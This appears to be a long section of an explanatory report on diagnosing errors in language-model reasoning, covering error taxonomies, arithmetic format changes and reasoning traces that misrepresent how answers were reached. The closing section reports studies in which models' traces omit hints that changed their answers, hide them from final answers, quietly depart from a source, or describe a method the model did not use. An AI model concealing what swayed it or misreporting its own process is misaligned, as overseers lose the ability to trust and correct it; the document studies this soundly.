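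### Three schemes and their uses

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) sorts 50 of a model's wrong answers by the smallest change that would make the reasoning correct. A calculator would have fixed 8% of them. Another 16% had the wrong number in an equation although the words were right, and 22% lacked one step. The rest needed substantial rewriting.

Sorting errors this way helps in choosing a remedy, because each type suggests one. The counting rule also matters. Arithmetic was the only fault in 8% of the traces, and another 34% had arithmetic slips along with other errors. Counting every trace with an arithmetic slip would give 42%, but a calculator alone could have corrected only the 8%.

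*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines nine types of error for school mathematics. The examples here are made up.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 9 + 7 = 15 |
| Counting | Counts Monday to Friday as four days |
| Context value | Uses 40 where the question gives 30 |
| Contradictory step | Finds 48, then continues with 84 |
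| Missing step | Prices a round trip but adds only the outward fare |
| Hallucination | Applies a discount that the question never mentions |
| Unit conversion | Turns 2 hours into 200 minutes |
| Operator | Prices 3 tickets at $8 each as 3 + 8 |
| Formula confusion | Uses the perimeter formula to find an area |

GPT-4 planted 1,800 errors, 100 of each type in each of two problem sets. Zhou and colleagues took errors from this collection for their study of student readers. Having equal numbers of each type is useful for testing which types a judge can detect, but it doesn't show which errors models make most often. The types are also too broad for some repairs, since a dropped carry would count as "calculation" along with every other arithmetic slip.

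Broad error types can become catch-alls, especially when a model does the labeling. Across several versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 348 labels to grade-school solutions with a missing step. Only 4 of these labels were right, and 132 were "calculation". Someone who trusted those labels might have added a calculator to fix solutions that were missing a step.

Barke and colleagues defined nine categories of agent failure and labeled each failed run by its first unrecovered failure. The table shows the share of failed runs in each category for three of their systems.

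| Category | Retail service (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and file tasks (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Invented or left out information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Misunderstood the goal and planned wrongly | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Had too little information from the user | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% |
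| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Met a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Met a system failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

The last four categories lie mostly outside the agent's reasoning, and they account for 41%, 33% and 30% of the failures, so this scheme helps decide who should fix a problem. A failed tool call might need a change to the agent if the agent made up an argument, or to the service if a valid request got no reply. Invalid calls never decided the outcome in these runs, probably because an agent that gets an error message can try again.

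Automatic labeling is still unreliable. Given the evidence AgentRx collects, GPT-5 chose the right category in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the system. On the retail tasks, it never identified the cases where the user had given too little information, although these were the largest group.

### The most that a fix could gain

In the example with 200 sums, dropped carries account for 27 of 60 failures, or 45%. That share would vary from one sample to another. For a share *p* of *n* failures, an approximate 95% interval is

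[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the interval for this type's share of the failures runs from about 33% to 58%. Removing this error completely would raise accuracy by at most the failure rate times the type's share of the failures. That is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points, which would take accuracy from 70% to 83.5%. For new sums of the same kind, applying the interval formula to 27 out of 200 puts the limit between about 9 and 19 points.

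The real gain will probably be smaller. A trace that no longer drops a carry may still fail for another reason, as 19% of the traces without a dropped carry did. The new format may not prevent every dropped carry, and it may cause errors in some answers that used to be right. The table below adds these losses one at a time, using made-up rates.

| Assumption | Net problems gained | Gain in accuracy |
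|---|---|---|
| Every affected sum comes out right | 27 | 13.5 points |
| One in five still fails for another reason | 22 | 11 points |
| The format also prevents only 80% of the dropped carries | 17 | 8.5 points |
| It also spoils 4 of the 140 right answers | 13 | 6.5 points |

Actual fixes have also gained less than their estimated limits. In the 2022 study, the model solved 14.3% of the problems. If a calculator would have fixed 8% of its failures, adding one could have raised accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by only about 3. The 8% came from just four traces, so the 7-point limit was very uncertain.

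Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at eight frequent error types, which made up about half of their labels. With this prompt, Llama's average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems fell from 1,110.9 to 1,078.5, a gain of 0.75 percentage points. Removing half of the failures would have gained nearly 6 points at the failure rate in the filtered sample, about 12%. At the failure rate measured in the test, it would have gained about 13 points, but that figure is too high because the test counted some right answers as wrong if they were written differently.

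An inspector who picks the largest of several groups of errors tends to overestimate its size, because a group may come first partly by luck. If dropped carries are the largest group, they are worth recounting in a fresh sample of failures before anyone builds a remedy.

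## Changing the format to remove a recurring error

When a count shows that one type of error causes many of a model's failures, the inspector can change the format of the written steps to make the faulty step easier or remove it. An inspector who can train the model can train it on examples in the new format, and one who can't has to describe the format or show worked examples in the prompt.

In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a remedy works best when it acts on the part of the process that is failing. For example, a majority vote over several sampled answers can cancel out random slips, but it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The table applies this idea to five common types of error.

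| Recurring error | Format change | Why it may help |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry | Write the answer's digits from right to left | Each digit needs only one column and the last carry |
| Digits from the wrong columns | Mark each digit's place, or pad the numbers to equal length | The model can match marks instead of counting positions |
| Lost track of the state | Restate the whole state after every step | The next step can read it from the line above |
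| Rule applied inconsistently | Spell out every operation | The model has less to guess |
| Slip in calculation | Have the model write code, and run it | The computer does the arithmetic |

Much of the controlled evidence comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic in 2023 and 2024. The models are now obsolete, but with them researchers could change the format while keeping everything else the same.

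### Carries and the order of digits

People add from right to left, but a model normally writes a number from left to right. Changing the last digit of one input can change the first digit of the answer: 499 + 500 = 999, but 499 + 501 = 1000. A model that writes the answer directly therefore has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

Writing the answer backward removes this difficulty. Number the columns from the right, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two digits in column *i* and *c*ᵢ the carry into it. The digit to write is the last digit of

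*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ.

The reversed answer doesn't show the carries, but the model can work out each one from the digit it has just written. In 499 + 501, the middle column contains 9 and 0, which add up to 9. The answer has a 0 there, so a carry must have come in and another must go out.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained models with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. One sum was `128+367=495` in the plain format and `$128+367=594$` in the reversed format. A short scratchpad gave the digit and carry for each column before the answer. A longer scratchpad also showed the digits still to be added and the addition for each column.

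| Format | Training examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Never reached (just over 85% with 10,000) | 13 |
| Reversed | More than 4,000 | 15 |
| Short scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 |
| Long scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 |

The long scratchpad needed the fewest examples, but the reversed format needed the fewest training tokens in total and adds almost nothing to the length of each answer.

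Lee and colleagues checked the explanation by giving the trained models two wrong answer digits and having them write the next one. With the reversed format, that digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. With the plain format, it was right only 50% of the time and often off by more than 1. The model trained on the reversed format had apparently learned to add one column at a time, so a wrong earlier digit could affect the next one only through the carry.

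*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) found that how much reversing the digits helped depended on how far carries had to travel. Random sums rarely have a long run of carries, and both digit orders worked on random sums longer than those in training, if each digit was marked with its place. In sums such as 381 + 619, a carry passes through every column. When these chains of carries were longer than any in training, only the reversed order worked. The plain order began to work once the researchers trained on more sums with long chains, so better training examples can sometimes replace a change of format.

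Reversal doesn't help with every kind of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues found it not particularly effective for multiplication. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to add four numbers at once, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907. The model learned faster with the plain order. In both formats, it learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, the opposite of the order taught in school. Training on intermediate steps did not remove this kind of pattern either.

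Zhao and colleagues explain that the model starts with the strongest statistical clue, which is that large leading digits in the inputs tend to produce a large leading digit in the total. A single lower digit doesn't help the model predict the answer's digit in that column unless it also knows something about the carry. The researchers found support for this when they replaced the thousands digit of the reversed training answers with a random one, and the model failed to learn any of the lower digits.

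The number of inputs may explain the difference from the earlier result. There are 100 possible pairs of units digits when adding two numbers, but 10,000 possible combinations when adding four. Reversing the answer makes the model start with the units digit, which may be the hardest one when there are four numbers.

### Keeping the columns aligned

A model that can add may still take digits from the wrong columns. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, examined the errors that models made on 11-digit sums after training on sums of up to 10 digits. The models often added the digits next to the correct ones. When the researchers placed the digits of each column side by side in the question, the models made the same kind of error in the answer, where they were off by one position.

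Index marks worked better. With these marks, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes

`a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1`.

To write the digit after `b`, the model can look for the other two digits that follow a `b`, however long the numbers are. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced the marks, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined them with reversed digits and FIRE, a method for representing token positions. The best of ten models trained on sums of up to 40 digits added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. Without the marks, none of the four position methods they compared worked on longer sums.

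This success was fragile. It came from one of ten models that saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples also made a large difference. How far the models could go beyond their training lengths depended on those lengths too. Models trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits reached only 10, 25 and 45 digits respectively.

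A simpler remedy is to pad numbers with zeros, so that 7 + 128 becomes 007 + 128. This puts the units digit in the same position in every problem. Lee and colleagues found that padding improved both the plain and reversed formats, though they later got the same benefit by adding a single symbol at each end of the example. Padding to a fixed width can't help with numbers longer than that width.

Another idea is to put random gaps between digits so that a model can't rely on fixed positions. In tests by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, this slightly helped two methods of handling token position and badly harmed two others, including FIRE. A format that works on one model may therefore fail on another for reasons a reader can't see in the text.

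### Restating the state

In a long procedure, a model can lose track of its current position even when every operation is easy. Restating the full state after each step puts the information close to where the model will use it next.

Xin had to change the format of the box-swapping task before it could measure anything useful. In early pilots with five unlabeled boxes, small models got almost none of the steps right. The published version, from October 2026, has four boxes, numbers them, and repeats both the swap and the arrangement on each line:

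`Step 3 (swap 1 and 2): 1:A 2:B 3:C 4:D`

Xin adopted the numbered boxes and repeated swaps so that the test would measure tracking rather than the ability to follow a format. Because the number of boxes changed as well, the pilots don't show how much each change contributed.

With the final format, Qwen3-14B solved 99.7% of the problems with 24 swaps, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version solved 44.7%. If a model gets each step right with probability *q* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting *k* steps right is

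*q*ᵏ.

A *q* of about 0.967 would give 44.7% after 24 steps. So even a small model can handle most single swaps when the current state is written out, but occasional errors still make it fail many long problems.

The same idea works for deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues marked each bit with a letter, so that 00110 became `a0 b0 c1 d1 e0`. The model then wrote `+ c - d +`, where `+` means even and `-` means odd. The count starts even, becomes odd at the first 1 (`c`) and returns to even at the second (`d`). Without these steps, models did no better than chance on strings five bits longer than those in training, but with them, all models trained on up to 40 bits were perfect on strings of 50.

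Restating the state doesn't guarantee that the procedure will work for longer problems, because the model may learn the usual number of steps along with the rule. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave models 24 linked points and had them trace a path to decide whether two of the points were connected. The path took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. A model with an ordinary scratchpad soon solved the training problems perfectly but failed the longer ones.

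Abbe and colleagues solved this with an "inductive scratchpad", in which each state depends only on the question *Q* and the state before it:

*s*ₖ = *g*(*Q*, *s*ₖ₋₁).

The researchers hid the older states from the model and renumbered the token positions so that the twelfth step looked like the second. The model could then trace the longer paths. For addition, one version trained on up to 10 digits worked on 18. Another trained on 4 digits worked on 26, but it needed the question to be written less naturally. On the even-or-odd task, models trained on 30 bits reached 50 or 55, depending on the random seed.

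Because the older states are hidden, the model can't recover from a wrong state by looking back at an earlier correct one. The format therefore suits tasks where each step is very reliable or where a program can check it.

### Explicit rules and code

Worked examples can leave a rule unclear. If no example in an addition prompt has a column that adds up to exactly 10, the model has to guess whether to start carrying at 10 or 11. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) spelled out every operation in their prompts, a method they called algorithmic prompting. A line in this style might read "7 + 5 + 1 = 13; 13 is at least 10, so write 3 and set the carry to 1". Compared with the best earlier prompts, these prompts cut errors by a factor of about ten on long even-or-odd problems, nine on addition, five on multiplication and two on subtraction.

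Extra detail helps only if each step is easier than the original problem. Lee and colleagues tried two long scratchpads for subtraction, which differ when the answer is negative. For 128 − 367, one subtracts column by column, gets −3 in the hundreds column and 61 in the other two, and calculates −300 + 61 = −239. The other first notes that 128 is smaller than 367, then calculates 367 − 128 and changes the sign. The second method is closer to what people do, but it performed considerably worse. Reading the traces showed that most of its errors came from misjudging which number was larger, while the column steps were usually right, so the comparison was the step to remove.

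For sines, the scratchpad used a series of powers and divisions that are hardly easier to compute than the sine itself. Lee and colleagues trained Davinci, a large GPT-3 model, on 1,000 examples in each format. Its answers were within 0.005 of the correct value 72.8% of the time with the scratchpad and 85.5% without it.

When the steps are hard arithmetic, it makes more sense to leave them to a computer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a language model turn each word problem into a short Python program, which an interpreter ran. On grade-school problems, this raised accuracy from about 66% with ordinary written steps to 72%. With much larger numbers in the same problems, accuracy fell to about 61% with programs and to less than 25% with ordinary steps.

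Code removes calculation errors but not mistakes in setting up the problem. If the model writes `3 + 8` for the price of three tickets at $8 each, the interpreter will return 11 instead of 24. The inspector should therefore read the program as closely as any other written step.

### Formats that did worse

Lee and colleagues also trained Davinci on addition and subtraction, again with 1,000 examples per format.

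| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34.0% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Long scratchpad | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The reversed format and the short scratchpad greatly improved addition but harmed subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had to unlearn the usual way of writing arithmetic, which it had seen often in its original training. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same habit should have hindered addition too. Someone who tested a new format only on addition would have missed the harm to subtraction.

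Sometimes any written steps hurt performance. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models to find the most frequent letter in a list, which they did well without steps, even on lists much longer than those in training. Adding a scratchpad made the final answers significantly worse and slowed learning. A simpler scratchpad that left out sorting the letters had a similar effect. The researchers argue that because a transformer can compare all the letters in parallel, steps that seem natural to a person can be harder for the model than the original task.

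Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) tested scratchpads more widely in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. They divided each step into five parts, such as the calculation, its result and the input still to be processed, and varied which parts were included. Their mathematical and reasoning tasks included sorting and evaluating polynomials, but addition was the only task where scratchpads helped with longer problems. Scratchpads did not help with longer versions of the even-or-odd problem, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had solved with steps. The index marks that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used may explain the difference.

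A model trained on a good format can still fail on problems outside the range of its training. Lee and colleagues trained a model on long scratchpads for sums of up to three digits, then gave it a four-digit sum. It copied 8465 as `[8,4,6]` and added the wrong numbers. Even when they supplied every intermediate step for 8465 + 3541, leaving the model only to copy out the answer, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

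### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a set of puzzle failures came from reasoning or from the format of the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

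2ⁿ − 1 moves,

and the model had to list all of them.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles. On harder ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, at around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached this difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had a basic limit in carrying out exact procedures.

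A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test. A full list of moves for a large tower would exceed the output limit, and some models had written that they were stopping to save space. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With the boat used in the test, versions with six or more pairs have no solution, but the test still counted them as failures. The reply also reported that several models could write a correct program for a 15-disk tower. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged errors in it.

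The output limit can explain only some of the results. The limit in the Apple experiments was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take roughly 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model lists them both while reasoning and in its answer, so a ten-disk solution could have fit. A 15-disk solution would need over 300,000 tokens and could not have fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to make its first wrong move in the ten-disk puzzle at about move 100, long before it could have run out of space.

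*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with changes that addressed the criticisms. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models produced the solution a few moves at a time to make length less of an obstacle, but they still began to fail at around eight disks. The critics were therefore right about River Crossing and the tallest towers, but the models of that time also made real mistakes in carrying out the moves.

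A different format removed those mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divided a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and used separate model calls for each one. Each call received the rule and the current state, but not the history of earlier moves. Several calls voted on every move, and the software discarded replies that showed signs of being unreliable. The system completed the puzzle without an error. This shows that a small, reliable step, with its state restated, can support a very long procedure, though it does not show that the model could have found the rule itself.

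The dispute also shows that the right remedy depends on the error. A truncated list needs a higher limit or a shorter form of answer, and an impossible puzzle should be removed from the test. Only a wrong move calls for a change in how the model works. Explaining the rule more fully, which had helped so much in 2022, did little here, probably because the models already knew the rule but made mistakes applying it.

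### Format and current reasoning models

Most users of current reasoning models can't choose the format of the hidden trace. They can rearrange the question, specify the steps in the visible answer, raise the reasoning setting or let the model run code. For ordinary arithmetic, the last two will usually be enough, as GPT-5's gains at higher reasoning settings suggest.

Commercial models still seem to shift digits and miss carries, though, when they add long numbers without written steps. An inspector who sees these errors in a system that has to answer at once could try index marks. But the experiments with those marks used small models trained on them, so the marks may not help a large model that is only given them in a prompt.

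Changing the format probably helps more when the difficulty is in organizing the work. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could infer the rules of games such as chess and blackjack from short game records. Most models found the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one unusual chess rule, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

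Jin and colleagues describe each round of reasoning as choosing a sub-question, answering it and updating a working answer. In their mathematical model, the error *e*ₖ after round *k* is

*e*ₖ = (1 − γα)*e*ₖ₋₁ − γε.

Here α measures how relevant the sub-question is to the problem, γ measures how strongly its result changes the working answer, and ε is the random error in the result. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each round removes 40% of the existing error before adding new noise. If the sub-question is misleading, with α = −0.2 and the same γ, each round increases the existing error by 10%. In this analysis, there is a best number of rounds, after which the added noise outweighs the benefit.

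A reasoning model can therefore fail by asking the wrong sub-question, answering it wrongly, or stopping at the wrong time and summarizing badly. Jin and colleagues added structure to the prompt based on which failure they expected, and report consistent gains without further training. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may not show the same weakness. But the result suggests that a useful format for a reasoning model may constrain which sub-questions the model asks or when it stops, instead of prompting for more steps.

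State tracking also remains a sensible part of the format to change. In the search task where correcting a single "new" or "visited" label helped models recover, a program could keep the list of visited states and print it before each step. The rest of the trace could stay the same.

### Testing the fix

A new format can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the targeted error, so the inspector should change one thing at a time, keep the model and settings the same, and run the old and new formats on the same fresh problems. The failures that prompted the change are not a fair test, because the inspector designed the new format to handle them.

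Suppose the new format for long sums has the model write each digit and carry from right to left, then copy the digits into the normal order. In this hypothetical test, the inspector tries the old and new formats on 200 new sums and sorts the failures by their first uncorrected error.

| First uncorrected error | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry | 27 | 6 |
| Digits from the wrong column | 12 | 11 |
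| Wrong sum of two digits | 9 | 8 |
| Digits miscopied into the answer | 2 | 9 |
| Other | 10 | 9 |
| All failures | 60 | 43 |

Dropped carries fell by 21, so the format seems to have worked. But miscopied digits rose by 7, as one would expect when the model has to reverse its answer. The inspector could now have a program reverse the answer instead, and should test that change separately.

The total hides how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 24 sums went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. If the format made no difference, the 31 changes should split about evenly. A rough test is

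*z* = (24 − 7) / √(24 + 7) ≈ 3.1,

and a value beyond 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance. Here an exact calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 300. A split of 12 to 7 would have been much less convincing, at *z* ≈ 1.1. When the model samples its answers randomly, the inspector should also run each format several times.

If the fix involves training, the inspector should test models trained with several random seeds and report the typical result as well as the best. The test should include some problems longer than the training examples, because the ten models trained by Zhou, Alon and colleagues looked equally good on familiar lengths but differed greatly on longer ones. The inspector should also check related tasks, as Davinci's subtraction results showed.

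The evaluation should also count the extra tokens the new format uses. If the old format uses 60 tokens per sum and the new one uses 150, the 200 sums take 18,000 more tokens and yield 17 more right answers, or about 1,060 extra tokens per additional right answer. Using those tokens for several attempts with the old format might do better. Some models improve even with meaningless filler, so it is also useful to compare the new format with one of the same length that lacks the targeted change, such as one that repeats the question instead of stating the carries.

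Finally, higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the new steps. Lee and colleagues trained some models on scratchpads with random digits and carries but correct final answers. These models needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy by learning to ignore the false steps. To check, the inspector can change a written carry in a few of the new traces. If the answers stay the same, the new steps may have little to do with the improvement, and reading them may not help explain the next error.

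## What readable steps leave out or get wrong about the model's process

If an inspector changes a carried digit in a model's written arithmetic and the answer changes with it, the inspector knows the model used that digit. People test few traces this way. Most just read them, and a trace that reads well can mislead. The answer may be right even though the steps don't lead to it. Something in the prompt may have determined the answer without appearing in the steps. The model may also describe one method and use another.

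### Right answers with invalid steps

In their Python experiments, Nye and colleagues found that a model could give the right output even when its trace didn't match the program's real execution. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch using iGSM, which generates synthetic school math problems and records exactly which quantities each solution needs.

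In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about walruses. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

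| Quantity | Step in the trace |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | *w* = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | *A* = 3 + *w* = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | *Q* = *A* = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | *m* = *Q* + *w* = 39, which leaves 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | *z* = *A* × *m* = 336, which leaves 14 |

A program checks four things in each trace. Every name a step uses must come from an earlier step. Each step must use exactly the quantities the problem prescribes for it. The arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the requested quantity. If the model wrote *m* = *A* + *w*, it would still get 16, because *A* and *Q* are both 21. But the step would fail the second check, because the number of manatees in a marsh isn't a number of organs.

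The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, up to 23 operations. Among right answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23.

At the hardest level, there were 750 such traces. Just over half (384) passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. A reader who checked the sums without rereading the problem would have found nothing wrong. In nearly all of the 384, some step used the wrong quantity. Most often the substitution happened to give the right value, as in *m* = *A* + *w*. In 119 cases, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

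Wrong steps often lead to a right answer by chance when every number lies between 0 and 22. This would happen less often with larger numbers, so the 31.6% is partly a product of the benchmark's arithmetic. The program couldn't parse the text of another 352 traces, though a person might have been able to follow some of them. The rise with difficulty is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in models trained only on valid traces, and doubling the length of training barely changed it.

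Puduppully and colleagues also trained some models on traces from different problems, and others on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into a block of randomly ordered tokens. None of these models ever wrote a valid trace.

| Traces used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
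| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model that wrote other problems' traces still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, which sounds remarkable until one looks at the last row. A model that wrote no trace did slightly better. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without writing, and on longer ones the borrowed traces were useless. (Always answering zero would score about 15%.)

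More surprisingly, the model solved three quarters of the 15-operation problems when 30% of the sentences in the trace were scrambled, compared with one quarter when it had no trace. The scrambled trace clearly helped, even though a person could have read only the later part of it.

A trace with no unnecessary steps is only weak evidence that the model planned. Earlier researchers had noticed that iGSM models compute only what the question needs, and took this as a sign that they plan. But in every training problem, the question was about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, in problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share of correctly answered problems whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all of these steps led toward the quantity in the original question. So the models had partly learned to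 compute toward the end of the chain, although most of their traces still had no unnecessary steps.

The researchers claim less than their title might suggest. An invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning, and they did not measure whether the traces were faithful. They think it is unwarranted to extrapolate directly from small models and synthetic problems to leading systems, and they accept that imperfect traces can still be useful for monitoring.

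### Influences that go unmentioned

A trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer in ways that checking the steps won't reveal. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues regularly changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In a larger 2025 test of two reasoning models, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

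In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option after seeing the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on it.

| What the prompt claimed | Switches to the hinted option | Trace acknowledged the hint |
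|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

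DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge matters a great deal. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words and accepted any match, scored the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because many traces mention the professor but then argue for the answer on other grounds. When Young only moved the chosen wrong option to the top of the list, models switched to it 186 times, so the 650 switches in the first row may include quite a few that happened by chance rather than because of a hint.

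These figures describe the hidden trace. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Someone who sees only a chatbot's answer will therefore miss most of these influences.

Models may also leave out hints that led them to a right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

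An unstated influence can come from a model's training as well as from the prompt. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source document when the task requires it. On one group of sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation and led to an output that departed from it. GPT-4o mostly departed from the source without mentioning it, in traces that discussed the document's structure. Claude's traces at least include a reason for departing from the source, but they look so responsible that a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction wouldn't notice that the model had done a different task.

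Reading a trace can lead someone debugging a model to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model picks a wrong option because of a sentence in the prompt stating that it picked that option before. The trace will contain an argument for the option, probably a flawed one because the option is wrong. An inspector can correct the flaw, but the model may then produce another argument for the same option. Rerunning the question without that sentence in the prompt would reveal the cause much faster.

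### Stated methods and internal ones

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

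A reader who believed that description would look for the wrong kind of mistake. For example, in 29 + 57 = 76, the last digit is right but the total is ten too low. A dropped carry could cause this error, but so could a rough estimate that was ten too low, even if the model never carried a digit.

The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. A scratchpad can contribute because the model reads it in later passes. But each line of a scratchpad still leaves out how the model produced it. For example, "9 + 7 = 16" records only the result. Written steps are therefore more useful for locating the step where a calculation went wrong than for explaining why that step failed.

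A model can also settle on an answer before it finishes writing its steps, and an error in the later steps can't have caused that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning "performative". The cut-off tests by Lanham and colleagues had shown something similar on easy science questions.

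Du's team also reports in the same paper that a small Qwen model was already more likely than not to reach the right answer after its first step, and stayed that way throughout, in 24% of responses in ordinary mode and 61% in the longer reasoning mode. The researchers conclude that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That seems too strong, because the model still wrote out its steps in the rollouts behind these figures. If a model always got a long sum right by writing it out, it would also look certain to succeed from the start, even if it had not yet worked out the answer.

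The results for wrong answers are more encouraging for someone debugging, because most wrong answers took shape while the model was writing. Only 1% to 3% of them were already likely from the first step without the longer mode, and 12.4% with it. It therefore makes sense to look for the cause in the text.

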